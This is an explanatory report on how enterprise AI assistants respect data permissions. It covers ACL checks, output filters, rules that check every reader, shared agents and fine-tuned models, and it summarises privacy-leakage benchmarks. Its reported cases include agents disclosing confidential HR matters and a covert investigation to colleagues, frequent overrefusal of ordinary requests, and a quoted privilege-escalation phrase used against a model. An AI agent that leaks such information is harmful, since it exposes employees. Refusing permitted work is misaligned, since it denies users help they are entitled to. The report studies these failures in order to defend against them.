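| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| PERMIT, its better version | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

When users added instructions such as "Pretend you have administrator privileges", Llama's leakage rose to 14% with rules in the prompt and to 1% with PERMIT. PERMIT's results are good, and it added little delay. Document permissions can't handle this task because each record mixed permitted and restricted fields.

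However, developers need access to the model's internal state, so a company couldn't on its own add PERMIT to Copilot. They also need training examples for each set of permissions, and the software has to specify which set applies. If Ben's set allows everything in the files he can open, PERMIT won't hide the merger from him. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of security and recommend using PERMIT in addition to existing access control.

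Most of the experiments on following access rules used small models or models that are now more than a year old. The best current models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same rules, but they would still have no information about a restriction that nobody has written down.

### Twenty thousand answers a day

Suppose a company's 1,000 employees each ask the assistant 20 questions a day, and 1% of the 20,000 draft answers, or 200, contain something the reader shouldn't see. A filter that catches 90% of those 200 would still let 20 through every day, or about 5,000 in a year of 250 working days.

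Even with a false alarm rate of only 2%, the filter would also block 396 of the 19,800 harmless drafts, and more than two-thirds of its blocks would be mistakes. At the rates implied by ARBITER's test, it would let through 18 forbidden drafts and wrongly block about 5,500 harmless ones, or five or six per employee each day. Many of the questions in that test were deliberately difficult, so ordinary office questions should cause fewer false alarms, but even a tenth as many would annoy people.

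Retrieval may increase a filter's false alarms. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested a filter for harmful content, which is a different task from checking permissions. The filter wrongly flagged 7% to 9% of responses in the control condition and 21% to 25% when an agent searched the web first. It also reduced the rate of harmful agent responses from 46% to 5%.

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let L be the cost of a leak and A the cost of wrongly blocking an answer. With the 2% false alarm rate, the filter is worth using if:

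180L > 396A

The filter is therefore worth using only if a leak does at least 2.2 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked answer. Suppose the company then repairs its permissions, and only two drafts a day contain forbidden material. The filter now stops an average of 1.8 leaks a day but still blocks about 400 harmless answers, so a leak has to do about 222 times as much harm. Leaking a redundancy plan may still be that harmful, but leaking an old budget probably isn't. The filter is therefore most valuable before the repairs, when the company is also most tempted to use it as a reason to postpone them.

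### When a filter is worth adding

The best argument for filters is that they can catch access the ACL wrongly allows. Suppose the company writes a rule that only HR and senior managers may learn about reorganisations before they are announced. A model that checks answers against this rule could keep Ben from learning about the merger, even though nobody has labelled the plan or noticed that its site is open. The rule would also cover copies of the plan and emails that discuss it in different words.

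To write the rule, the company has to state who should have access to what, at least for one subject. This is practical for a few subjects where a leak would do serious harm, such as redundancies, acquisitions and disciplinary cases, but much less so for everything employees might ask about. The results for long policies also suggest that a model would apply a huge rulebook badly. When the company announces the reorganisation, someone has to change the rule, or the assistant will keep refusing to discuss the news.

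A refusal can reveal information. If the assistant answers Ben's question about a merger in March but refuses the same question about February, he can guess the month. The simulated attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiment used refusals and the removal of passages to choose its next question. Tracing the problem to the restructuring plan, removing that source and generating the answer again is usually better than refusing. Ben then gets advice based on the forecast and the customer contract, without a message that draws attention to what is missing.

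A filter can also help without blocking anything, by recording suspicious answers and the files behind them so that an administrator can group the alerts by file. Ten alerts about Ben and his colleagues might all lead to the restructuring plan, and closing its site would stop them all from recurring. False alarms then take some of the administrator's time but don't stop anyone's work. But the log needs protection, because it collects the company's most sensitive answers in one place.

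Filters work best after a permission check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates post-filtering "Insufficient alone" and, in its main example, uses it only as a second layer. This concern applies more strongly to an output filter, which acts even later, after the model has received the text.

A company should measure both false alarms and missed leaks on its own questions before it lets a filter block answers. An administrator can easily count false alarms by reviewing what the filter flagged, but missed leaks are much harder to find. In the example with 20 missed leaks a day, the filter passes about 19,400 answers a day, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find only about one leak.

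## Whose permissions count when other people will read the answer?

Ben emails Ana to ask who will look after his customer contract while the colleague who negotiated it is away. Ana asks the assistant to draft a reply. It searches with her permissions, which cover four documents:

G(Ana) = {D1, D3, D4, D6}

The disciplinary file (D6) explains the absence, so it matches Ben's question well, and the draft tells him that the company has suspended his colleague. The draft also suggests a stand-in and mentions her pay, which comes from the salary table (D3). The permission check correctly found that Ana may read both files, but it didn't check Ben, who may read neither.

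Ana might notice the word "suspended" and delete it, but she is less likely to notice that a sentence such as "He won't be back before the 14th" gives Ben the date of the hearing.

### Checking every reader

Bhatt and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, argued in September 2025 that an assistant should use a document only if everyone involved in the exchange may read it. If U is the set of participants, document d passes when:

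ACL(d) ∩ S(u) ≠ ∅ for every u in U

The assistant may then use only the documents that all the participants can open. For a message from Ana to Ben, these are:

G(Ana) ∩ G(Ben) = {D1, D3, D4, D6} ∩ {D1, D2, D4, D5} = {D1, D4}

The rule removes the salary table and the disciplinary file but keeps the restructuring plan (D4), because the plan's site is open to all staff. Ben might therefore learn from the new draft that the contract will pass to the merged team in February. If the permissions matched the company's intentions, the rule would leave only the handbook.

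How many documents the rule excludes depends on who is writing to whom. When Chloe replies to Ben about next year's budget, the assistant loses only the salary table and keeps the sales forecast and the contract. Ana's reply loses more because HR and sales have few documents in common. The loss can also grow with the number of readers. If ten people can each open 90% of the relevant documents, and the gaps in their access are independent, only about 35% of the documents (0.9¹⁰) are open to all ten. People in the same team usually lack access to the same documents, so they would lose less.

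*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes the less drastic approach of adjusting the level of detail to the recipient. In its example, an employee with a legitimate reason to ask about a confidential quarterly report gets an overview without the sensitive figures or client names. This would preserve more useful context, but a model would have to decide what to leave out, and it would make the same kinds of mistakes as an output filter.

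Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception to their rule, when the user reviews each draft before it goes out. The assistant may then ask for the user's explicit consent to use a document that a recipient can't open. An assistant that sends messages by itself has to leave the document out. They add that the rule also defeats hostile messages, because unless the user consents, a document the sender isn't allowed to read never reaches the model, however the message is worded.

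Consent works best when the person giving it is entitled to share the information. Bhatt and colleagues write that a user should control "her sensitive information", which is reasonable for her own mailbox. But the disciplinary file belongs to the company, whose policy may forbid Ana from telling Ben about it. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. An ACL usually records only who can open or edit a file, so the software can't check whether Ana's consent is valid.

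### Group chats, shared documents and meetings

In a group chat, the asker's colleagues see the answer as soon as the assistant posts it. According to *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in group conversations, if there are K private facts and N people in the chat, the assistant has to get N × K decisions right.

Of the products described here, Copilot in Teams group chats, which Microsoft offers as a public preview, comes closest to what Bhatt and colleagues propose. Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks. If everyone in the chat can open the sources it used, or if the answer came from the web, it posts the answer in the chat. Otherwise it shows a private preview to the asker, who approves or rejects it.

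Ana therefore sees the exact text before Ben does, which gives her more information than a request to use "Case file 14" would. However, the model has already read the disciplinary file before she sees the answer, and the file may have shaped it in ways she can't see. Asking for consent before the search results reach the model, as Bhatt and colleagues propose, would avoid this when Ana says no. A rejection can also reveal something, because everyone in the chat gets a message that a response could not be shared. If Ana had asked when Ben's colleague would return, Ben could guess that the answer is sensitive.

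When Microsoft announced the feature, it promised that each participant's access would follow existing permissions. That is true of the files themselves, which Ben still can't open. But the approval step exists so that Ana can show him information from those files, and Microsoft acknowledges in its instructions that a response may contain such information.

Glean avoids the need for approval by restricting the search. In Public Mode, its assistant answers in Slack channels using only content that is public or that anyone in the organisation can find, according to Glean's *Manage permissions and security*. Users can request a private answer that also draws on restricted sources. The assistant doesn't respond in channels that include people from outside the company.

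Glean's *Your AI coworker in Slack with context across every system* gives the example of an assistant that pastes a private pay document into a public channel because the person asking had access to it. Glean claims to prevent this "entirely". That claim holds for the salary table, but the documents that every employee in the example company can find, {D1, D4}, include the restructuring plan. Glean's method would treat the plan as common knowledge and could quote it to a whole channel.

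Leena AI's assistant follows the asker's permissions and then decides where to post the answer. According to *Group Chat Agent for Slack*, answers about an employee's own data, such as a payslip, go to a private message, while general answers go to the channel. This protects Ben's payslip if he asks about it in the channel. A contract that Ben is allowed to read but others in the channel are not is harder to protect, because it isn't his personal data. The documentation describes no check of the other members' permissions, so the contract is protected only if the software identifies the answer as unsuitable for the channel.

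People may gain access to a shared document after the assistant has added material to it. Suppose Chloe asks the assistant to improve a planning document that she shares with Ana. Under the rule Bhatt and colleagues propose, the assistant checks the permissions of everyone who can read the document before it retrieves supporting material. Chloe and Ana can both read the salary table, so the assistant may use it. A week later Chloe shares the document with Ben, who can then read whatever the assistant took from the table, even if he can't open the table itself. To prevent this, the software would have to record the sources of each passage and check their permissions again whenever someone gains access to the document. A sensitivity label inherited from the table would at least warn Chloe before she shared the document.

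A meeting summary may have no source document. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe meet to discuss the quarter, Ben leaves at 11:30, and the other two then spend ten minutes discussing redundancies. If the assistant sends one summary to everyone on the invitation, Ben learns what they said after he left. The software could record who was present for each part of the meeting and write Ben's copy from the parts he heard. But companies often want summaries for people who missed the meeting, so attendance alone would be too strict a test. The organiser would need to choose who may receive each part.

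### Agents that use another person's access

Employees can now build their own assistants, usually called agents, and share them with colleagues. Suppose Ana builds one to answer questions about parental leave. She connects it to HR's files through her own account and publishes it to the whole company. When Ben uses it, it searches as Ana. If the connection covers everything she can open, Ben can now get information from every document in the example:

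G(Ben) ∪ G(Ana) = {D1, D2, D3, D4, D5, D6}

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, allows this by default. Microsoft warns that using the maker's credentials "could lead to oversharing" and lets administrators require each user to sign in instead. An agent answering Ben would then search only what he can open. The change applies at once to every agent in the affected part of the system, and agents that run on a schedule stop working because nobody is there to sign in. In a February guide to security risks in agents, Microsoft (2026) lists sharing an agent with the entire organisation as a cause of unintended access.

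OpenAI's agents can also use either account. The builder can have each person sign in, or give the agent a connection that everyone shares. In Slack the connection has to be shared because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack can't pause the agent while each user signs in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* warns that if a builder publishes an agent with their own connection, anyone who can use the agent may be able to reach data "as the creator". It recommends using a service account, which belongs to the agent instead of a person, and giving it only the access the task needs.

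Builders can also limit the requests an OpenAI agent sends to an app, but these limits don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a search for something else can still return an email that contains the word. If Ana wants to keep her agent from reading disciplinary files, she should therefore connect it to a service account that can't open them.

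In direct messages, Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, works through the user's own account. In shared channels, it uses its own service accounts. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains this choice by concluding that when several people direct one agent, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to apply. An administrator decides what Claude can reach in each channel, and everyone there gets the same access. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* presents this as an advantage: "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." So if an administrator gives a channel access to a code repository, members who have no access of their own can still have Claude read it.

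This means the administrator has to work out what everyone in the channel should see. Anthropic suggests matching the channel's access to its "least-privileged member", but there may not be one. For example, Ana might have access to the salary table and the disciplinary file, while Ben has access to the forecast and the contract. Copying Ben's access would let Ana read answers from the contract, and copying Ana's would let Ben read answers from the disciplinary file. The only safe choice is the set of documents that every member can open, which the administrator has to recalculate whenever someone joins. Anthropic also observes in the same article that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start, which encourages administrators to grant more than that.

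Anthropic plans to add a check so that Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the asker's own permissions allow it. Ben could then no longer use Claude to read a repository he can't open, but he would still see the answer if Ana asked about that repository in the same channel.

Anthropic also argued that a shared channel couldn't become a "side door" into someone's private documents, because Claude used no personal accounts there. But according to *Claude Tag*, an entry on a personal website, employees have been able to use their own connectors for requests in a channel since September 2026. Ben can therefore see an answer drawn from Ana's connectors, as he can in Teams.

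Researchers working on agent identity want systems to record both the person and the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a framework from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, under which an agent no longer acts as if it were the user. It proves who it is and that it is working on the user's behalf. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how. The agent presents its own credentials and the user's token, and receives a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. If Ben used Ana's agent this way, SharePoint could require both Ben and the agent to have permission:

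G(Ben) ∩ G(agent)

The logs would also show that Ben had asked through the agent, whereas with Ana's credentials they would show only Ana. But the token identifies who is asking, not who will read the answer, so systems that use it must also check the recipients. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that reads records, sends a draft to a second agent for review and delivers the result to someone outside the company. They argue that each step needs its own authorisation, because permission to read the records doesn't determine who may receive the draft.

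### Who may use a fine-tuned model?

Companies also fine-tune models on their own documents, for example to draft contracts in the house style. A fine-tuned model can reproduce or paraphrase those documents, and its weights have no ACLs. If the training files included the salary table, the software can't remove the table's influence when Ben asks a question.

Bhatt and colleagues reject several ways of making such a model safe for everyone. One of them, differential privacy, adds noise during training so that no single document has much effect. Formally, adding or removing a document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Information about a merger, however, may be spread over many documents. For k documents, the limit becomes:

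e^(kε)

With ε = 1 and 20 emails about the merger, the limit is about 485 million, which gives no meaningful protection. Making ε small enough to protect all 20 emails would require so much noise that the model would learn little of use.

They propose instead that a person may use the model only if that person may read every document in its training data. This is easy to apply if the company has already chosen the users. The software goes through the documents once and keeps only those that every user can open. A model for Ana and Ben could learn from D1 and D4.

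If the company hasn't chosen, it has to balance the number of users against the number of documents. Bhatt and colleagues represent the choice as a graph, with people on one side, documents on the other, and a link wherever a person can open a document. A biclique is a set of people and a set of documents in which every person has a link to every document. Any biclique gives a permissible model, and the number of links is a rough measure of its value. The example company has five bicliques that can't take in another person or document:

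| People | Documents that all of them can open | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, Chloe | D1, D2, D4, D5 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Ana, Chloe | D1, D3, D4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | D1, D4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Chloe | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Ana | D1, D3, D4, D6 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The largest biclique links Ben and Chloe to four documents, so the company would train a model for them on the handbook, the forecast, the contract and the restructuring plan. The plan is included because of the bad site setting. If the company corrected the setting first, this biclique would shrink to six links, the same number as the one for Ana and Chloe. The company would then have to choose between a model trained on documents about sales and one trained on documents about pay and restructuring.

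Three people can form only seven groups, so a computer can try them all, but fifty people can form more than a quadrillion. Finding the biclique with the most links is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. For each distinct ACL in the collection, the software finds every document that all of the ACL's users can open, then adds anyone else who can open all of those documents. It discards results with too few users or documents and picks the remaining one with the most links. The example company has only four distinct ACLs, and starting from the one on the sales forecast, {Ben, Chloe}, produces the largest biclique.

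The shortcut finds the largest biclique whenever the people in it are exactly the people on some document's ACL. Bhatt and colleagues think this is likely in companies where a few ACLs cover most documents. The shortcut can miss the largest biclique where employees share files one by one. Suppose three files are open to Ana and Chloe, and each is also open to a different project manager. The largest biclique has two people and three files, for six links. The shortcut starts from one file's ACL, which lists three people, and finds that they share only that file, for three links. The company would then get a model that is less useful but equally secure, because the shortcut returns only bicliques.

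Microsoft offers an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which was still in limited preview in early 2026 and required at least 5,000 Copilot licences. The person building the model chooses SharePoint files and the security groups that will use the model. The software then leaves out any files those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would let it include more files.

The protection is weaker once the model exists. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the software copies the training files and records their ACLs at the time of tuning. If Chloe closes the restructuring plan's site a week later, Ben can still use a model that learned from the plan. Microsoft says an administrator has to change the model's permissions separately. That would mean removing Ben's access to the model or retraining it without the plan.

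The guide also states that DLP rules on the original files don't apply to the copy, and that the owner of a tuned agent can change who uses it at any time. It doesn't mention checking whether new users are allowed to read the training files. Microsoft's FAQ says that data governance policies persist through training, but it also advises customers to treat each model as a copy of the data. Customers should follow that advice, because it matches what the guide describes.

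### What does the rule prove?

Bhatt and colleagues claim that checking every participant before retrieval "provably protects confidentiality". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If the disciplinary file never reaches the model, the draft can't depend on what the file contains, so Ben can't learn its contents from the draft. An output filter can't guarantee this. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent that already holds restricted material discloses it only to the right users, so success depends on the model's behaviour. Under the participant rule, the model wouldn't have the material.

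The guarantee covers only information that goes through the check. If Ana types "His colleague is suspended, so be tactful", the check doesn't cover that information because her request has no ACL. The rule also tests documents one at a time. Ben is allowed to read both of the monthly payroll reports that the assistant used to work out a new colleague's salary, so the assistant could include the same calculation in a message to him. If Ana consents to the use of a restricted file, the guarantee no longer applies to that file.

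Bhatt and colleagues also assume that the ACLs are correct, leaving wrong and changing ACLs to future work. Their rule would therefore let the assistant use the restructuring plan in every message among Ana, Ben and Chloe.

The assistant must know who the readers are, too. If Ana writes to a mailing list, the software has to look up its current members, and it can't know who will join next month and read the archive. Recipients outside the company are a bigger problem, because they usually appear on no internal ACL. When Ben writes to his customer, the documents they can both open may be none at all:

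G(Ben) ∩ G(customer) = ∅

Strictly applied, the rule would stop the assistant from quoting a customer's own contract to that customer. Ben would have to approve almost every external email that uses company information, and people who approve the same request twenty times a day soon stop reading it. The company could reduce the number of requests by recording which documents Ben may share with which customers, but ordinary ACLs don't contain that information.

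Removing a document can also make a reply worse without making it safer. An assistant that has read the disciplinary file can avoid promising Ben that his colleague will be back on Monday. Without the file, it may promise Monday based on an old holiday calendar. Ana would want the assistant to use the file to avoid that mistake without mentioning the reason, but the rule forbids this because even leaving out the promise can reveal something. Bhatt and colleagues report no measurements of how often the rule would remove context that a reply needs. The product they cite as evidence of real-world use, Copilot Tuning, applies the rule to training data, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work for everyday email.

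The rule also doesn't cover what happens to a message after Ana sends it. Ben can forward her reply to the customer, who wasn't a participant when the assistant wrote it. An email system could keep a list of the reply's sources and warn Ben before he forwards it, but it couldn't stop him from repeating the contents over the phone.

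## Why does the push for complete answers work against data boundaries?

Ana's first draft to Ben was relevant and thorough. It told him why his colleague was away and who could stand in. A less thorough assistant would have exposed less. Leaks like this may happen because developers and users reward complete answers more reliably than they reward leaving out what the reader shouldn't see.

The proposed mechanism has three steps:

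1. Developers tune the search to miss nothing relevant, so sensitive passages reach the model along with the ones it needs.
2. Developers train the model on ratings of its answers, and fuller answers tend to get better ratings.
3. Users notice when an answer lacks something they need, but rarely notice an improper disclosure. If the assistant leaves out a contract's renewal date, Ben complains. If it tells him about the merger, he may simply be glad to know.

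The first step is well documented, for example in Microsoft's guidance on its Retrieval API.

There is some evidence for the third. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent through 240 steps of simulated personal and office work and found 87 privacy failures. In 67 of them, the agent had completed the user's task. In one failure, a user asked the agent to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, and the agent revealed a covert investigation to that employee. A user who checked only that the meeting was in the calendar would have missed the disclosure.

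Omissions can be hard to see too. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to mark leaks and omissions in pairs of answers from AI agents. The raters hadn't seen the emails and files the agents had read, so they found omissions mostly by comparing the two answers. Ben sees only one answer, so he can't tell when it leaves out a fact he has never heard of. Users therefore push for completeness mainly where they already know roughly what the answer should contain.

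The second step is the least certain, because AI companies rarely publish what they tell their raters about completeness or other people's privacy, but experiments show that such an effect is possible. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) created 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer the assistant used any accessible information it judged relevant, while in the other it asked before using emails or files from another context. Neither answer contained an improper disclosure.

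The researchers fine-tuned several models on each version, then tested them separately on what is appropriate to share. Models trained to use information freely lost 70% of their accuracy on average, while those trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%. Two models lost 17% and 19% of their accuracy after fine-tuning on real customer support conversations, while fine-tuning on school mathematics barely reduced accuracy. The customer support models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and resistance to malicious requests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

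These experiments rewarded acting without asking, which is related to giving complete answers but isn't the same. The newest model was GPT-4.1, and the researchers trained the models on example answers instead of ratings. Goel and colleagues show that training a model to be helpful can damage its judgment about privacy, even without bad examples, but not that this happened to the models behind Copilot or any other commercial assistant.

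### Privacy as appropriate flow

Most research on this problem relies on contextual integrity, an idea that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

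Ana can send an employee's salary figure to the company's payroll provider without violating anyone's privacy, but including it in her reply to Ben would violate the employee's privacy. A rule that simply classed pay as secret would treat both messages the same way.

Contextual integrity also makes finer distinctions than intended access. The company wants Chloe to read the salary table, and she may use it to prepare a budget, but the company would not want her assistant to quote the table in a retirement speech. No ACL can express that difference, so the assistant has to work it out from the situation.

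### Testing office messages

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this at work. They wrote 25 scenarios by hand and generated another 100 with Gemini 3 Pro. In each, an employee asks an agent to find information and send it to a superior, a subordinate, a peer, another part of the organisation, or someone external.

The agent normally finds eight relevant pieces of information, four that the message needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. Let E be the essential set, S the sensitive set and D the set of items the final message discloses. For each scenario, the researchers measured:

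leakage = |D ∩ S| / |S|

violation = 1 if D ∩ S ≠ ∅, otherwise 0

conveyance = |D ∩ E| / |E|

Leakage is therefore the share of sensitive items that got out, and the violation rate is the share of messages containing at least one. Conveyance measures how much of the necessary content the agent passed on. These are the averages for the nine models:

| Model | Leakage | Violations | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
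| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok 3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

The violation rate depended heavily on who received the message. Averaged over the nine models, about 40% of messages to superiors contained a violation, compared with 36% to peers, 30% to other parts of the organisation, 23% to outsiders and 21% to subordinates. The models seem to have treated outsiders as a risk and colleagues as mostly safe. That is a poor assumption for preventing oversharing, because oversharing usually exposes information to colleagues.

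When GPT-5 had more items to sort, it leaked a smaller share of the sensitive ones, but more of its messages contained at least one leak. When the items were longer, it passed on more of the essential content and also leaked more.

Fu and colleagues then varied the instructions. The neutral version of one request asked the agent to summarise code quality problems for a colleague. A second version asked for a "thorough, concrete summary" with all relevant context, and wording of this kind substantially increased GPT-5's leakage and violations. A third version, in which the user listed specific sources and details, nearly doubled the violation rate. However, the published example of that version tells the agent to mention that management has discussed putting the colleague on a performance improvement plan. An agent that mentions this is following instructions, so part of the increase reflects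 a careless user.

Asking for a more thorough message produced one that contained more sensitive information and slightly less of what the recipient needed.

Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more information and leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models overlook sensitive details in long documents, and that larger ones prioritize the user's instructions over unstated norms. They did not test either explanation. If the first is right, the smaller models' lower leakage doesn't show that they are better at judging what to withhold. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced violations only slightly.

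Privacy prompts did somewhat better. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also lowered conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. When a prompt made the model reason about the sender, the recipient and each item, the violation rate was 22.1% and conveyance was 84.9%.

Part of that improvement came from GPT-5 sharing less information overall. Deleting items at random from its messages until conveyance fell to 84.9% would have cut leakage from 11.2% to about 10.2%. The reasoning prompt cut it to about 9%, so it made the model slightly more selective.

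### How strong is the trade-off?

Across the 45 combinations of model and direction, the correlation between conveyance and leakage was 0.40, so differences in conveyance account for only about 16% of the variation in leakage. Fu and colleagues describe the correlation as a persistent trade-off between privacy and usefulness, though they acknowledge that it is "not a fixed frontier", since some combinations achieved high conveyance with little leakage. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, for example, conveyed almost the same share of the essential content, but Grok 3 leaked more than twice as much.

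The two DeepSeek models also strongly affect the result. Calculated from each model's averages in the table, the correlation is 0.54 for all nine models but only 0.13 without those two. This suggests the trade-off depends heavily on models that left out a lot, although seven models are too few to rule out a connection.

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leakage rate, 6.1%, but conveyed only 53% of the essential content. Randomly deleting items from GPT-5's messages until they conveyed that little would give a leakage rate of about 6.4%, so DeepSeek-R1's low rate doesn't show that it is better at judging what to share.

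Software also generated most of the scenarios and judged all the messages. Three office workers checked a sample and agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the labels that marked items as essential or sensitive. In 43 cases, the AI judge disagreed with most of the workers about whether a message had used a sensitive item, and in 38 of those it had missed a leak. The real leakage rates are therefore probably a little higher than those in the table.

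### From CRMArena-Pro to the newest models

Agents showed even less restraint in an earlier test, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They were given access to an invented company's customer database and told they were talking to a customer. Some questions were requests for other customers' details, internal performance figures or confidential company rules, and the only correct response was to refuse. The models refused between 0% and 2.9% of these questions.

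A prompt that told the agents to decline such questions helped some models much more than others. In single-question tests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 0% to 34%, and its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. GPT-4o mini refused 63% of the questions and its success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at only 8.5%, while Llama 4 Maverick barely changed.

The scoring counted anything except a clear refusal as a failure, even when an agent tried and found nothing, so the low refusal rates don't measure how much information the agents revealed. The setup was also unrealistic because it gave a customer-facing agent access to every customer's records, which a company shouldn't do.

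The models in both tests are now old. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, introduced AgentCIBench in June, a test of 15 newer agents on 117 everyday requests that involve messages, calendars, to-do lists and other apps. Each request has items the answer must include and items it must leave out. An answer counts as useful if it includes everything in the first group, and as a leak if it includes anything from the second. These are the results for five of the agents:

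| Agent | Useful answers | Leaks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 shows that an agent can be useful while leaking fairly rarely. GPT-5.4 leaked almost as rarely, but partly because it often refused to answer. When it did answer, it leaked 32% of the time. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between usefulness and leakage was 0.49, which could have arisen by chance (p = 0.06).

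Goel and Gurevych chose the scenarios by searching for requests on which other models both completed the task and leaked data, so the test favours cases where the two go together. Even on these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the task without leaking most of the time. The selection also makes the leak rates much higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

Even Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when it had to operate the apps through a screen, leaking in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced an answer. In one run, the user asked it to check a to-do list and send Nora a status update on what remained. It noted that every item was still unchecked and sent all 12, including entries about a vet and a dry cleaner. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential HR information about three employees into an update for their manager's peer.

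*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a built-in conflict. The study simulated 4,410 pairings in which two agents talk to complete a task, such as one user's agent negotiating with a landlord's. Models that shared more of what the task required also leaked more, a connection the paper calls "a structural feature of current agentic systems". All seven models were small or older open ones from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, so the results can't support a claim about current systems in general.

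The paper's results also count against a structural connection between complete answers and leakage. A prompt about contextual integrity cut leakage by about 61% on average, with almost no effect on how much of the necessary information the agents shared. That should have been very difficult if the connection were structural. Another prompt, which stressed that the task must succeed, raised leakage by 39% even though it included an instruction to complete the task "without sharing any unnecessary or private information".

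The reasoning versions of Qwen3 leaked more than the non-reasoning ones, but extra reasoning slightly reduced GPT-5's leakage in the office scenarios, so it is unclear whether reasoning reduces leakage.

The newest models still leak protected information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of models and agent software in October, using 936 tasks that an agent could complete without revealing anything protected. Every combination completed between 94% and 99% of the tasks, but leaks ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers had kept only tasks on which another agent leaked, so these rates are higher than ordinary use would produce.

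Many task instructions encourage completeness without asking for anything private, for example by requesting a briefing that the reader can understand without other documents. In one task, someone in HR asks for an update about a job candidate. GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check and included details from it in the message to the hiring manager.

The agents were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences. A restructuring plan is mostly ordinary prose, so it doesn't look sensitive the way a credit card number does.

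The software running the model also affected how often it leaked data. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and in 43.6% in a rival program called OpenClaw. Testing each task only once can understate the risk. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46% of tasks.

### Is the conflict inherent?

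Write N for the facts a fully useful answer needs and F for the facts its reader shouldn't learn. An assistant can be both complete and discreet if:

N ∩ F = ∅

Most of these tests meet that condition by design. In the office scenarios, for example, the essential and sensitive items are separate, so a perfect agent would score 100% for conveyance and 0% for leakage. When models leak there, they are failing to separate sensitive items from essential ones, and better models or instructions could reduce these failures.

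Goel and Gurevych found that instructions can greatly reduce leaks. They tried three prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One told the agent to read only what the task required, another gave it a short checklist, and the third made it name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person before writing. Among the requests the agents answered, the leak rate fell from about 52% to between 16% and 19%. The share of useful answers rose by 16 to 23 percentage points.

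Part of the gain in usefulness may have come from GPT-5.4, which had refused so many requests without the prompts. When prompts explain how to decide what belongs in an answer, a model has less reason to refuse altogether. A separate filter, given no information about the task, removed sensitive material from finished messages. It also reduced leaks, but the share of useful answers fell from 63% to 22.5%.

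Prompts don't always work this well. Staab and colleagues found that a basic privacy instruction changed the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points. Their agents worked through a series of tasks while new emails and events arrived, which is probably harder than writing one message from information already in view.

A system that plans each disclosure before acting got better results. It traces where every item came from, estimates what the recipient already knows and could infer, and then removes details, blocks the message or asks the user. Across six models, it raised the share of completed task sequences without a detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points while keeping most of the agents' usefulness.

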